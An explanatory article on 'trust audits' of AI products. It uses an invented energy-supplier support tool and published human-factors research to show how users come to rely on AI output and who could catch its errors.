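# Trust audits of AI product interfaces: where users rely on AI output and who can catch its errors

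## What is a trust audit of an AI product?

A trust audit reviews an AI product from its users' point of view. The auditor lists the points where someone acts on the system's output, traces what happens when that output is wrong, and identifies the first person who could notice and stop the error. The term comes from product designers, who use it loosely, and there is no standard procedure. Most of the underlying ideas come from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines.

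In this example, an energy supplier has an AI support tool with four parts: (A) a chatbot that answers customers' tariff questions directly, (B) email drafts that a support agent edits and sends, (C) case summaries that the billing team reads weeks later, and (D) refunds under £50 that the system issues by itself. The supplier and all its figures are invented.

A customer on a fixed tariff asks the chatbot whether it costs anything to leave early. The tariff carries a £45 exit fee, but the chatbot answers that there is none. The customer switches supplier, finds £45 on the final bill and complains. The drafted reply repeats the mistake, and the agent, who has a long queue, tidies the greeting and sends it. The system then refunds the £45 without anyone's approval, because the sum is under the limit. Weeks later a billing clerk opens the case summary, reads that no fee was due, and closes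 the account. Of the three people who saw the error, the agent probably knew the tariff and the clerk could have looked it up.

A test of the model's accuracy would count the chatbot's reply as one wrong answer and stop there. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, and the chatbot and the email desk each handle 2,000 messages a week. Each then produces 100 wrong messages. If customers notice 10 of theirs and agents notice 70, then 90 errors get through at the chatbot and 30 at the email desk, with the same model and the same score. The arithmetic is:

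errors that get through = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a checker notices and corrects. Experimenters can measure it by planting known mistakes. If customers kept catching one error in ten, halving the chatbot's error rate would still let 45 errors through, more than the email desk passes with the weaker model. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors become harder to detect as systems improve, because the output looks more convincing. If so, the gain from a better model would be smaller than the formula suggests.

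### Trust and reliance

The agent who sent the wrong draft may not have trusted it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that much later work builds on, defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. Reliance is a behaviour, the act of using the output. The review draws on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator who trusts a machine may not have time to switch it on, and a support agent may send a draft they doubt because they have no time to check it.

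Asking people how much they trust a system can therefore mislead. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who scored participants on their general complacency towards automation. In one condition, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people adjust their trust better when a machine's performance changes. A manager who used that questionnaire to pick careful reviewers would have chosen the people who missed more failures. An audit needs records of what people sent, paid, changed or looked up.

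Those records sort into four cases, depending on whether the output was right and whether the person accepted it.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance (error caught) |

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, so a team has to look at both rows. An agent who rewrites every draft from scratch never overrelies on the tool but also gets no use from it.

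Real messages fit the table less neatly, because a draft can give the right fee and the wrong date, and an agent can keep one sentence and delete another. Acceptance is also an imperfect sign of reliance, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. An agent who would have written "£45" unaided agrees with the system but doesn't rely on it. Some experimenters therefore record a person's answer before showing the AI's advice, then count how often the person switches. A product team can rarely do that with live work, but it can at least judge each claim in a message (the fee, the date, the amount owed) separately.

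The human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley named the two failures in a 1997 review, calling overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". They added "abuse", meaning automating a task without due regard for the effect on human performance. This tends to make the operator's job a by-product of the automation. The energy supplier would be doing this if it introduced AI drafts, doubled each agent's email quota and assumed that the agents would still read carefully.

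Researchers recommend calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the machine's reliability. Overtrust exceeds the system's real capability and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and leads to disuse. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and put the benefits of automation at risk.

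Lee and See also ask whether trust is specific, meaning that it follows the reliability of each function rather than that of the whole system. Suppose the supplier's chatbot is right 99% of the time about opening hours and 80% of the time about exit fees. The answers look alike, so a customer who got the right opening hours last week has no reason to be warier about the fee, and an average accuracy figure on the help page would not change that.

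*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found no single definition of appropriate trust and reports that the term is repeatedly confused with appropriate reliance. Despite its name, a trust audit can assess reliance more dependably than trust, because reliance leaves evidence in emails and payment records.

### Why wrong output gets past people

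Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, stress that people do this even when other information contradicts the system, and warn that it erodes their ability to control the system. The bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, as the agent did with the exit fee. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, if a customer mentions a dialysis machine at home and the case summary leaves this out, the billing clerk sees no false statement that might prompt a check.

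Descriptions of overreliance tend to focus on users accepting incorrect output. Overreliance also has to include accepting incomplete output, because an audit that checks only for false statements would pass the summary that omits the dialysis machine.

In a flight-simulator experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick divided 80 student volunteers into two groups and gave one group an automated aid. The aided volunteers had a much lower response rate than those who flew on instruments alone, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). These were students in a basic simulator, not airline pilots, but expertise seems to offer limited protection. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the evidence on complacency, a related failure in which people stop monitoring a machine properly.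 Complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, as they do for a support agent with a full inbox. It affects both novices and experts, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

Generative AI makes the checking harder. When ordinary software fails, it often leaves a sign: a page does not load, a form rejects a date, a total comes out blank. A language model writes wrong sentences as fluently as right ones, with no error message. Ibrahim and colleagues add that citations, tidy structure and an assertive tone resemble expert writing, so readers mistake polish for reliability. Each of these is a trust cue, which is anything in the interface that leads a user to infer that the output is dependable. In one case they describe, lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that did not exist. Nothing on the page distinguished them from real citations, so the only way to find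 out was to look the cases up. The effort this takes is the verification cost.

Making AI output easier to check may not be enough if people feel no need to check it. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes clinicians who unconditionally accepted a medical tool's predictions in cases where its developers knew some were wrong. The tool included a gallery of similar patients that showed how the model reached its results. Its co-builders liked the gallery, but the wider audience did not use it. This is an anecdote from the tool's developers, with no count of cases, and the model was not generative. Still, it suggests that a plausible answer alone can discourage checking, whatever technology produced it.

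Marai and colleagues also report that a German court held Google directly liable in 2026 for false statements in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Google argued that users knew not to trust such text blindly, but the court rejected this defence because it found that readers had no indication that the content was unreliable.

### The label and its narrower meaning

In design practice, "trust audit" can mean almost any check on whether a product deserves its users' confidence. Scott, in *The AI You Shipped Has a Personality Nobody Chose*, a newsletter from the design company ZURB, urges teams to run one on their top AI feature within the week. The team compares its marketing copy with the feature's real output, describes the assistant's personality, checks whether its best answers are merely average, and asks whether a chat box is the right form. These checks are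 sensible, since a landing page that oversells the chatbot raises customers' trust before they use it. But a team could finish the audit without learning who would notice an error in the output, such as a wrong exit fee.

The narrower kind of trust audit sets out to answer that, and it leaves the team with three things:

- **A map of trust touchpoints.** A touchpoint is any place where a person sees, uses or is affected by AI output and may act on it. The energy supplier has four.
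- **A first checker for each error path.** An error path is the route of a wrong output from the model to the harm, with everyone who meets it on the way. The first checker is the first person on that path who could notice the error and stop or repair it in time. For the chatbot this is the customer. For the automatic refund there may be nobody.
- **A list of gaps, each with a fix.** One gap at the chatbot is that the customer sees no tariff terms beside the answer, and a possible fix is to show the clause on exit fees.

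This version of the audit combines existing work. Its account of reliance comes from human-factors research, and published design guidance, such as Microsoft's framework on overreliance, covers part of the review. Organising the audit around the first checker is a choice, and no experiment has shown that it finds more problems than other arrangements.

Companies already commission other reviews of AI products, and the exit-fee case shows where they differ.

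| Review | What the reviewer examines | Likely finding in the exit-fee case |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | The model's output on a set of test questions | One wrong answer, counted in the error rate |
| Security audit | Ways for an attacker to reach data or manipulate the system | Nothing, since nobody attacked it |
| Compliance audit | The product and its records, against laws, contracts and policies | Perhaps a breach of rules on customer information |
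| Trust audit | What people do with the output, and who could catch a mistake | Three people met the error and none of them stopped it |

The reviews depend on one another. Without an error rate from a model evaluation, a trust auditor can say where errors would get through but not how many to expect. A compliance auditor may confirm that a human reviews every email, but that doesn't show whether the reviewer catches errors. Ibrahim and colleagues call for a similar shift in research, from judging a model's outputs to judging the outcomes for the people who used them, if necessary days or weeks later. The supplier's billing summaries need to be assessed with that kind of delay, because nobody acts on them until long after the model writes them.

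### How seriously experts take overreliance

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants rate anonymously, see one another's reasoning and may revise their ratings. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 8th of 24 risks when the experts chose the three that worried them most, but only 20th by expected severity. The two rankings come from different groups, since all the experts chose top concerns but only those who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity. The researchers also suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what worried the panel. Its top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and small, recurring errors such as wrong bills are hard to place on such a scale.

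Neither ranking isolates the problem a trust audit deals with, because the survey's definition of overreliance also includes emotional dependence on AI and the weakening of social ties. One participant described something closer to the support agent's situation, commenting that people lose their suspicion of generative tools over time because the tools are nearly accurate, and end up trusting them for everything. Another participant expected firms that buy AI models to ignore even effective measures against overreliance, because the firms have reasons not to use them.

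Incident records are a second kind of evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and used three language models to label which ones involved people relying on AI without adequate checking. They counted an entry only if all three models agreed, and one researcher validated the labels. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, while their share of all reported incidents did not fall. These records can't be used to calculate how often such failures occur, because they leave out errors that someone caught but didn't report and errors that nobody noticed.

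The researchers concede that there is little evidence about overreliance on language models and that known harms are often isolated cases. They attribute this partly to the lack of valid ways to measure overreliance. They may well be right, but without measurements the problem could be small or large, and a company that wants to know how large its own problem is will need to count errors in its product.

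## How do you map the places where users rely on AI output?

Before a company can count the errors in its product, it has to know where people encounter the AI's output and what they do with it. A trust audit maps one task at a time, from the user's first input to the final consequence. This works better than listing screens, because one answer can pass through several screens and people before it does any harm. The procedure below combines practitioners' guides with research on reliance.

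1. Choose one real task. AI-Native PM's *Run the human factors audit*, a guide for product managers, asks for one sentence that names the user, the task and the moment. For the energy supplier it could read: "A customer on a fixed tariff, about to switch supplier, asks whether leaving early costs anything." The moment matters because a customer who is only comparing tariffs may look up the fee later, while one who is about to switch probably won't. A product that does three distinct jobs needs three maps.

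2. Draw the path from input to consequence. The design researcher Victor Yocco (2026), in *Beyond Generative*, recommends a similar drawing for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. It shows the system's actions, the information going in and out, the choices the system makes, and the points where a user reviews or approves something. For a trust audit, the path has to continue after the conversation ends. The exit-fee chat might last two minutes, but its consequences run on for weeks, through the final bill, the complaint, the refund and the closed account.

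3. Mark every point where the product shows, stores or forwards AI output, and every point where a person or another system acts on it. Stored text belongs on the map even if nobody seems to read it, since someone may open it later.

4. Record four things at each point: what the output states, what the person does next, which trust cues surround it, and what a mistake would cost. Specific entries are more useful than general ones. "There is no exit fee" can be wrong in a way that someone could check, whereas "tariff information" can't. In the same way, "sends the email" describes an action and "reviews the email" only describes a hope.

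AI-Native PM recommends working in a live session with real data instead of a demo account. One person uses the product and another takes notes, because the user adapts to its flaws too quickly to notice them. The guide also suggests timing how long it takes to verify the three most consequential outputs using only what is on the screen. The tester of the supplier's chatbot could not finish this check because the screen shows no tariff terms to compare with the answer.

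### Touchpoints that a screen review misses

A designer who clicks through a product sees AI output only where the product displays it, but people also move output elsewhere. For example, a support agent might paste a sentence from an AI draft into a message to a colleague, or a manager might export a month of case summaries to a spreadsheet. Copying usually removes any label, link or warning beside the text, so the next reader sees only a statement from a colleague.

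*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies the ways people's work with AI agents fails, describes this loss. When agents retrieve, rewrite and pass along information, users find it harder to tell where it came from and whether anyone verified it. An error that nobody notices can then spread to later steps. At the energy supplier, the billing clerk may find the same statement about the exit fee in the chat transcript, the email and the case summary. These look like three sources that agree, but the email and the summary only repeat the chatbot's mistake.

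To find these touchpoints, engineers can list every place where the product saves AI text, and every page, report, export or other program that reads it. The team can also work backwards from a consequence, such as a closed account, and ask the clerk who closed the account what they read and where they thought it came from. If the team found that the supplier exports its case summaries to a debt-collection agency, they would add a fifth touchpoint to the map, which appears on none of the supplier's screens.

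People who are affected by AI output but never see it also belong on the map. The customer whose dialysis machine is missing from the case summary has no access to the summary, but the billing team will make decisions about their account without knowing about the machine.

The evidence may also have disappeared by the time a late reader needs it. In *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)*, Yocco (2026) points out that a user who leaves their desk while an agent works misses any explanation that appears only during the wait. He recommends a permanent record that shows how the system reached a result. The billing clerk was not present for the original conversation, so the map should note which sources stay attached to the summary.

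### How people judge an interface

The fourth step of the mapping procedure includes trust cues, which teams easily overlook because many are ordinary design choices. The MATCH model in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) explains how these cues work. An AI model may deserve trust for its ability, the purpose its makers built it to serve, or the soundness of its process. Users can't observe any of these directly, so they judge from cues.

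The cues come from three parts of a product. The first is the AI-generated content. The second is transparency, which covers accuracy figures, explanations and documentation. The third is interaction, which covers how the product looks and how people use it, including a chat format, a polished layout or ratings from other users.

People process these cues either systematically, by examining the information and reasoning about it, or heuristically, by applying a rule of thumb such as "machines are more reliable than people" or "a system that explains itself must be capable". Rules of thumb are often useful. People depend on them more when they lack the knowledge or motivation to examine the information, so the same cue can affect two readers differently.

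Liao and Sundar illustrate this with HealthChecker, an invented app that suggests diagnoses to patients and sends them to their doctors. A doctor can compare a suggested diagnosis with her own, but a patient can't and may accept it because he thinks machines are reliable or because it matches what he already suspected. The app's sleek design and chatbot, which Liao and Sundar call irrelevant cues, also raise the patient's trust, although neither is evidence that the diagnoses are right.

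They call a cue warranted if the company uses it truthfully, it reflects a real quality of the model, and it leads the intended users to trust the model about as much as they should. To test the last condition, they suggest checking whether people's trust changes when the model's quality changes. A mapping team can more simply ask whether each cue would look the same if the output were wrong. The supplier's logo and the chatbot's confident tone would, but the tariff clause beside the answer would not, because a customer who read it would see the £45 fee.

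The question also separates wording that suggests evidence from evidence that someone can inspect. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for both in 368,644 chatbot answers that users had replied to. They found phrases that invoked research, experts or another outside authority in 31.9% of the answers, but a written web address in only 1.33%. The saved conversations may not include every source that users saw on screen, but the gap is wide. The map therefore lists a phrase like "according to our tariff terms" separately from a link to the terms.

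Links and labels need the same scrutiny. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) warns that users may treat the mere presence of a citation as proof. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that chatbots often reduce references to "static decorations". In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), confidence and source labels raised participants' trust before they knew whether an answer was right.

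MATCH has limits as an audit tool. It is a conceptual model with a hypothetical worked example, and Liao and Sundar call for studies of what people actually notice. They also set aside trust in the company behind a product to focus on trust in the model. An audit has to include trust in the company, because a customer who asks the supplier's chatbot about a fee is likely to take the answer as the supplier's own.

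### The Decision Node Audit

The closest published relative of this mapping procedure is the Decision Node Audit, which Yocco sets out in *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)*, a Smashing Magazine article from April 2026. Its purpose is to decide what an interface should tell users while an agent works. A decision node is a point where the system stops following fixed rules and makes a choice based on probability. Yocco explains the eight steps with a tool that searches legal contracts for liability clauses:

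1. Get the team together, including the engineers who built the AI. For the contract tool, the team also includes a practising lawyer.
2. Draw the whole process. A lawyer uploads a fifty-page PDF, the system converts it to text and scans it for liability clauses, and the lawyer waits until the tool highlights some paragraphs.
3. Find where things are unclear, meaning where the AI compares options that have no perfect match. Law firms word these clauses differently, so the search involves guesswork.
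4. Identify the "best guess" steps, where the system uses a confidence score to make its choice.
5. Examine the choice. The engineer explains that the tool scores each paragraph by its similarity to standard clauses from the firm's past cases.
6. Write clear explanations of what the system is doing at that moment.
7. Update the screen, replacing a vague loading message with the new text.
8. Check for trust, by making sure that the messages give users a simple reason for any wait or result.

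Yocco also describes two products on which teams used the method. The first belongs to an insurance company that he calls Meridian. Customers uploaded a police report and photographs of a damaged car, waited about a minute while the screen showed "Calculating Claim Status", and received a risk assessment and a proposed payout range. They grew frustrated because they couldn't tell whether the AI had read the police report.

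The audit found three steps that depended on probability: estimating the repair cost from the photographs, scanning the report for details that affect liability, and matching the claim to the policy. The team gave each step its own message, such as "Verifying Policy Coverage". The system logged more than 50 events per claim, and the team hid the ones that did not matter to customers. Yocco sorts events by impact and by how easily someone can reverse them. The wait was as long as before, but he reports that the messages restored users' confidence.

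The second product reviewed vendors' contracts for a procurement team. Its progress bar read "Reviewing contracts", and team members worried about missing clauses while they waited. The audit found that the AI had to decide whether a 90% match with the company's liability rules was good enough. The new message said that the liability clause varied from the standard template and that the system was analysing the risk. According to Yocco, this gave users confidence and showed them where to look more closely later.

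Yocco uses the "Wait, Why?" test to check such a map against real behaviour. A user thinks aloud while watching the agent complete a task, and the researcher notes the time of every question, such as "Is it stuck?" In a study of a healthcare scheduling assistant, the screen did not change for four seconds, and participants kept asking whose calendar the system was checking. The team divided the wait between two messages, one about the user's availability and one about the provider's schedule, and users expressed less anxiety.

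### Why confidence is not enough

The Decision Node Audit helps engineers and designers examine the system's real logic together, and it can correct an overstated claim. In the contract example, the interface ends up describing the highlighted text to the lawyer as a potential match, not the definitive clause. But the audit's final step checks whether users feel confident, which they can be even when the result is wrong.

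In the Meridian case, Yocco doesn't report that the assessments became more accurate or that customers caught more mistakes. If the AI misread a police report, the screen would still show that it was reviewing the report, which would reassure the customer about the document the AI got wrong. Yocco says users knew where to focus if an assessment seemed inaccurate. That helps people who already have doubts, but many errors look plausible.

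In an example from his later article, insurance professionals told Yocco that they tend to ignore progress messages and judge the final figure. If they expect a premium between $500 and $600, they accept a result of $550 at once but stop and recalculate if it is $900. They would presumably accept $550 just as quickly if it were wrong.

An experiment with 752 people suggests that showing the AI's reasoning can make this worse. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), participants predicted hiring decisions with advice from an AI. In the second half, they also saw each candidate's rating for personality fit and were told that the AI didn't have it. Before each recommendation, one group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking", a second read a short account of the AI's reasoning, and a third read a long one.

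Participants agreed with the AI in 77.3% of these later cases when they saw the spinner, 81.3% when they saw the short account and 81.7% when they saw the long one. The personality rating improved accuracy in every group, by 18.2% with the spinner, 16.2% with the short account and 15.0% with the long one. People who read the reasoning made less use of information that they had and the AI lacked. A support agent who remembers the exit fee is in a similar position.

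*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) studied people checking the finished work of a web-browsing agent. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Several accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable.

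The sample was small, and part of the gap may reflect the tasks, which differed for each summary. The researchers then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. In a further test, twelve people located errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

Neither experiment tested brief status messages like Meridian's, but together they make it plausible that such messages could raise confidence without helping anyone catch an error. A team that measures only confidence would count this as a success.

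Mapping only the decision nodes also misses errors that arise where the system isn't guessing. Yocco treats the conversion of the PDF to text as a step that follows strict rules, but the software can misread a figure in a scanned contract, and every later step would then use the wrong number. The supplier's chatbot could also correctly retrieve an exit fee from a tariff table that is a year out of date.

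### What an audit for errors adds

The map also needs a specific wrong output at each point. Yocco's agent journey map already has a place for these, since it includes points of failure, such as a payment that exceeds the available funds, and ways to recover from them. For the chatbot, the team would write "says there is no exit fee when the fee is £45" and then ask what would look different to the customer if the answer were correct.

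The entry should include the assumptions behind the output. In an earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants asked the agent to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets. In six of twelve completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. The chatbot's answer about the exit fee similarly depends on an assumption about the customer's tariff.

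Yocco also proposes simulated misbehaviour testing, in which researchers make an agent fail on purpose and study people's emotions, their attempts to recover and the repair of their trust. An audit for errors first has to record whether the participant noticed the failure.

It also must not treat silence as approval. Yocco suggests counting an autonomous action as accepted if nobody changes or reverses it within a set period, such as 24 hours. This is convenient, but it can't distinguish actions people approved from actions they never saw. The supplier's mistaken £45 refund would count as accepted the next day because nobody at the company had looked at it.

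These additions are consistent with Yocco's wider aims. In *The Psychology Of Trust In AI*, he warns against "trustwashing", his term for designing an interface that leads people to trust a flawed system.

### Correcting the map with evidence from real use

A map drawn in a meeting room shows how the team thinks people use the product, and observing users often changes it. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) recorded 18 events in which biologists using an AI analysis tool encountered its built-in AI reviewer checks. The biologists only glanced at the checks in 13 of these events and inspected them closely in four. A map drawn without observing them would probably have shown the checks as a safeguard. The study didn't measure whether the checks helped anyone find errors.

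At the energy supplier, an observer could sit with support agents during a busy hour and note which windows they open before sending a draft, what they copy and where they paste it. Agents may read more carefully with someone beside them, so a single visit is likely to make their checking look more thorough than it usually is. Even so, watching agents is better than asking them what they do. AI-Native PM cites a trial in which experienced software developers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually worked 19% slower.

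Think-aloud sessions help explain the behavior an observer sees. One participant in the aquarium task remarked that the agent was not on the official website, which defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway. To an observer, this would have looked like a failure to notice. The difference matters for design because a clearer warning may help someone who missed a problem but will do less for someone who saw it and carried on. Liao and Sundar recommend the same method for finding out which rules of thumb people apply. They also caution that people may know they should examine a feature but rarely do so in practice, and a think-aloud session could hide this by prompting them to be thorough.

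Usage logs cover far more cases, but in less detail. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users visibly questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers. Biswas and Lin labelled the rest as accepted, which means only that the user continued without visibly objecting. The records don't include clicks on sources or checks outside the chat, so some of those users may have looked up the answer elsewhere.

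A company can log more than this in its own product, including opened links, exports, and the time between opening a draft and sending it. It still has to interpret the data carefully. Yocco treats frequent corrections as a strong sign that users doubt an AI's ability, but the log would also show a correction when the support agent tidied the greeting and left the wrong fee in place.

Staff can trace each support complaint from the harm back to the output that caused it. A complaint that begins "your chatbot told me" identifies a touchpoint immediately. But complaints are a skewed sample, because customers protest about unexpected charges and few will report a refund they weren't owed. A customer who pays a fee the chatbot invented may also never learn of the mistake.

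### The map of the support tool

The table shows a finished map for the energy supplier. It follows the customer who asks about leaving a fixed tariff early. The details and sums are invented.

| Touchpoint | What the output states | What happens next | Trust cues | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Chatbot answer | The customer's tariff has no exit fee | The customer switches supplier | The supplier's logo, an instant reply, a confident tone | An unexpected £45 on the customer's final bill |
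| B. Email draft | The £45 charge was an error | The agent edits the draft and sends it | The correct name and account number, agreement with the chat transcript | A false statement in writing from the supplier, and staff time to correct it |
| C. Case summary | No fee was due and the case is resolved | Weeks later, a billing clerk closes the account | A place in the official account record, a "resolved" status, no AI label | A wrong balance, or a missed medical need if the summary omits one |
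| D. Automatic refund | The supplier owes the customer £45 | The system pays without anyone's approval | A "refund approved" notice with an exact sum | £45 that the supplier was entitled to keep |

The outputs depend on one claim, that the tariff has no exit fee, and this claim looks more official as it is passed along. The customer reads it in a chat window, where some people might expect mistakes. By the time the billing clerk reads it, it is in the company's own records, and nothing there shows that a language model wrote it.

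The last column also shows that the person who relies on an output isn't always the one harmed when it is wrong. The customer loses £45 by trusting the chatbot, but the clerk loses nothing by trusting the summary and would need several minutes to check it.

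## Who is the first person able to catch an error?

A finished map lists everyone who meets a wrong output. The next step is to work out which of them could stop it. The first checker is the earliest person on the error path who meets four conditions:

1. They see the output before it does harm. A customer who reads the chatbot's answer before switching supplier meets this condition, but a manager who reads the transcript a month later doesn't.
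2. They have evidence to judge it by, from a source other than the output itself. The tariff terms count. An earlier chat that contains the same mistake does not.
3. They have the knowledge and time to use that evidence.
4. They have the power to stop or repair the error.

Someone who meets only some of these conditions is a nominal checker. Suppose a team leader at the energy supplier is copied on every email that agents send. The customer already has the email by the time the team leader can read it, although this looks like a second review on a process diagram.

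The list is a synthesis, and the closest published work is about people who supervise high-risk AI systems. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a supervisor needs causal power (an action that would make a difference), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and the options), self-control (the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it on supervisors at work.

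The audit's version separates evidence from the ability to use it because the two gaps have different remedies. If the agent can't see the tariff terms, the screen needs to change, but if the agent has no time to read them, the quota needs to be smaller. The audit's version also adds a deadline and leaves out intentions, which are hard to establish from a screen or a log. Intentions can still matter, though. If a supplier wrongly tells a customer that he owes nothing, the customer may be able to correct the mistake but not want to. An auditor should therefore note any motive to stay silent beside the four conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, so better job design may help among staff.

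An audit should test power in practice, because some controls only appear to work. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or a workplace where people disregard the supervisor's actions by default. The support tool would have a pseudo-option if a clerk could flag a case summary as wrong but nobody read the flags.

The conditions are also matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave "sufficient" vague on purpose, since some settings demand more knowledge or power than others. An auditor still has to set a threshold, and timing the task helps with the time condition. Suppose agents have 90 seconds for each draft and need three minutes to find the clause on exit fees (both figures are invented). An agent who already knows the fee could correct the draft, but a new colleague could not. The cautious choice is to test the least experienced person who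 regularly does the job, during a busy hour.

Legal standards for human oversight draw a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that under the EU's AI Act, organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the UK, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has drafted new guidance on automated decisions. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that token oversight will not be enough and that the human must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to override it. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement such involvement inconsistently. Both sets of rules are narrow, and a chatbot's mistake about a £45 fee probably falls outside them. The EU requirement applies to high-risk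 systems, and the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* says the British rules cover decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person.

### How to trace an error

The tracing procedure deals with one touchpoint and one type of error at a time:

1. Write out the wrong output in full, for example "Your tariff has no exit fee."
2. Mark the moment of harm. For this answer, it comes when the customer commits to the switch. Someone who notices afterwards may get the money back but can't prevent the charge.
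3. List the people who meet the output or its effects, in order, including people outside the company.
4. Test each person against the four conditions, and stop at the first who meets them all. For everyone before that, record which condition they lack.
5. Repeat the trace for the next type of error.

The first person able to catch an error may be a staff reviewer, such as an agent who corrects a draft, the user, or a third party. For example, if a case summary gives the wrong moving-out date and the supplier bills the new tenant for the old tenant's energy, the new tenant may be the first person who can tell that the date is wrong. They know when they moved in, have a tenancy agreement to prove it and can dispute the bill before paying.

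Sometimes nobody can catch an error before it causes harm. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. If a technician typed a certain series of commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. The only sign of the fault was the pain patients felt after the radiation had reached them.

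The first person able to catch an error can depend on the type of error, even when the people and the screen stay the same. An agent reading a draft email will probably spot a wrong customer name, because the right one appears at the top of the account. Suppose instead that the supplier waives the exit fee in the last seven weeks of a contract, and the draft gives the £45 fee correctly but leaves out the waiver. Every sentence in the draft is true, so the agent would have to remember the waiver or find it in the terms. The same agent may therefore be able to catch the first error but be only a nominal checker for the second.

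Whether a user can catch an error depends as much on what the user knows as on the error itself. An early draft of *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman and Kummerfeld, 2024) makes this point about machine translation. Users who don't know the other language will struggle to identify any mistake, those who know some of it may notice glaring ones, and experienced speakers may pick up subtle choices of wording. An audit that records only "the user checks the translation" therefore doesn't identify the first person able to catch an error.

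### Errors that leave nothing to notice

In the later version of that draft, Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) explain why omissions are so difficult. Design guidelines often recommend making it easy for users to dismiss or correct an AI's output. But users can recover from a bad choice by the AI only if they notice it and have enough context to judge it. Glassman and colleagues call an interface "AI-resilient" if it helps users do both without much extra effort.

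Their main example is Glassman's search for how the chance of having twins changes with a mother's age. Google's AI answer listed rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for women over 35. These looked high to her, but a second box on the results page gave the same figures. She then opened the source and found that both boxes had taken their figures from it, and that it described women who had used assisted reproductive technology. The source also gave an even higher rate for women under 35, which both boxes had left out. The figures were accurate but didn't answer her question, and nothing in the search results showed this.

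Another search turned out better because the results disagreed. Two extracts about folate in pregnancy gave doses that differed tenfold, so Glassman opened both sources and learned that the higher dose was for women at higher risk of a particular birth defect. The matching figures about twins had given her no such reason to check.

A summary is the hard case because the reader sees only what the AI kept. Glassman and colleagues compare this with a spam filter. The user can see and delete junk that the filter lets through, but may never know that it hid a real message. To check a summary for important omissions, the reader has to read the original as well, which removes most of the reason for having a summary. A second AI could look for omissions, but someone would have to check its choices too.

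Glassman and colleagues also argue that people need enough context to form their own well-informed opinion in parallel to the AI. An explanation of why the AI chose something may not provide that context. A note that the summary "covers the key billing points" would explain the selection to the billing clerk without revealing that the customer had mentioned a dialysis machine.

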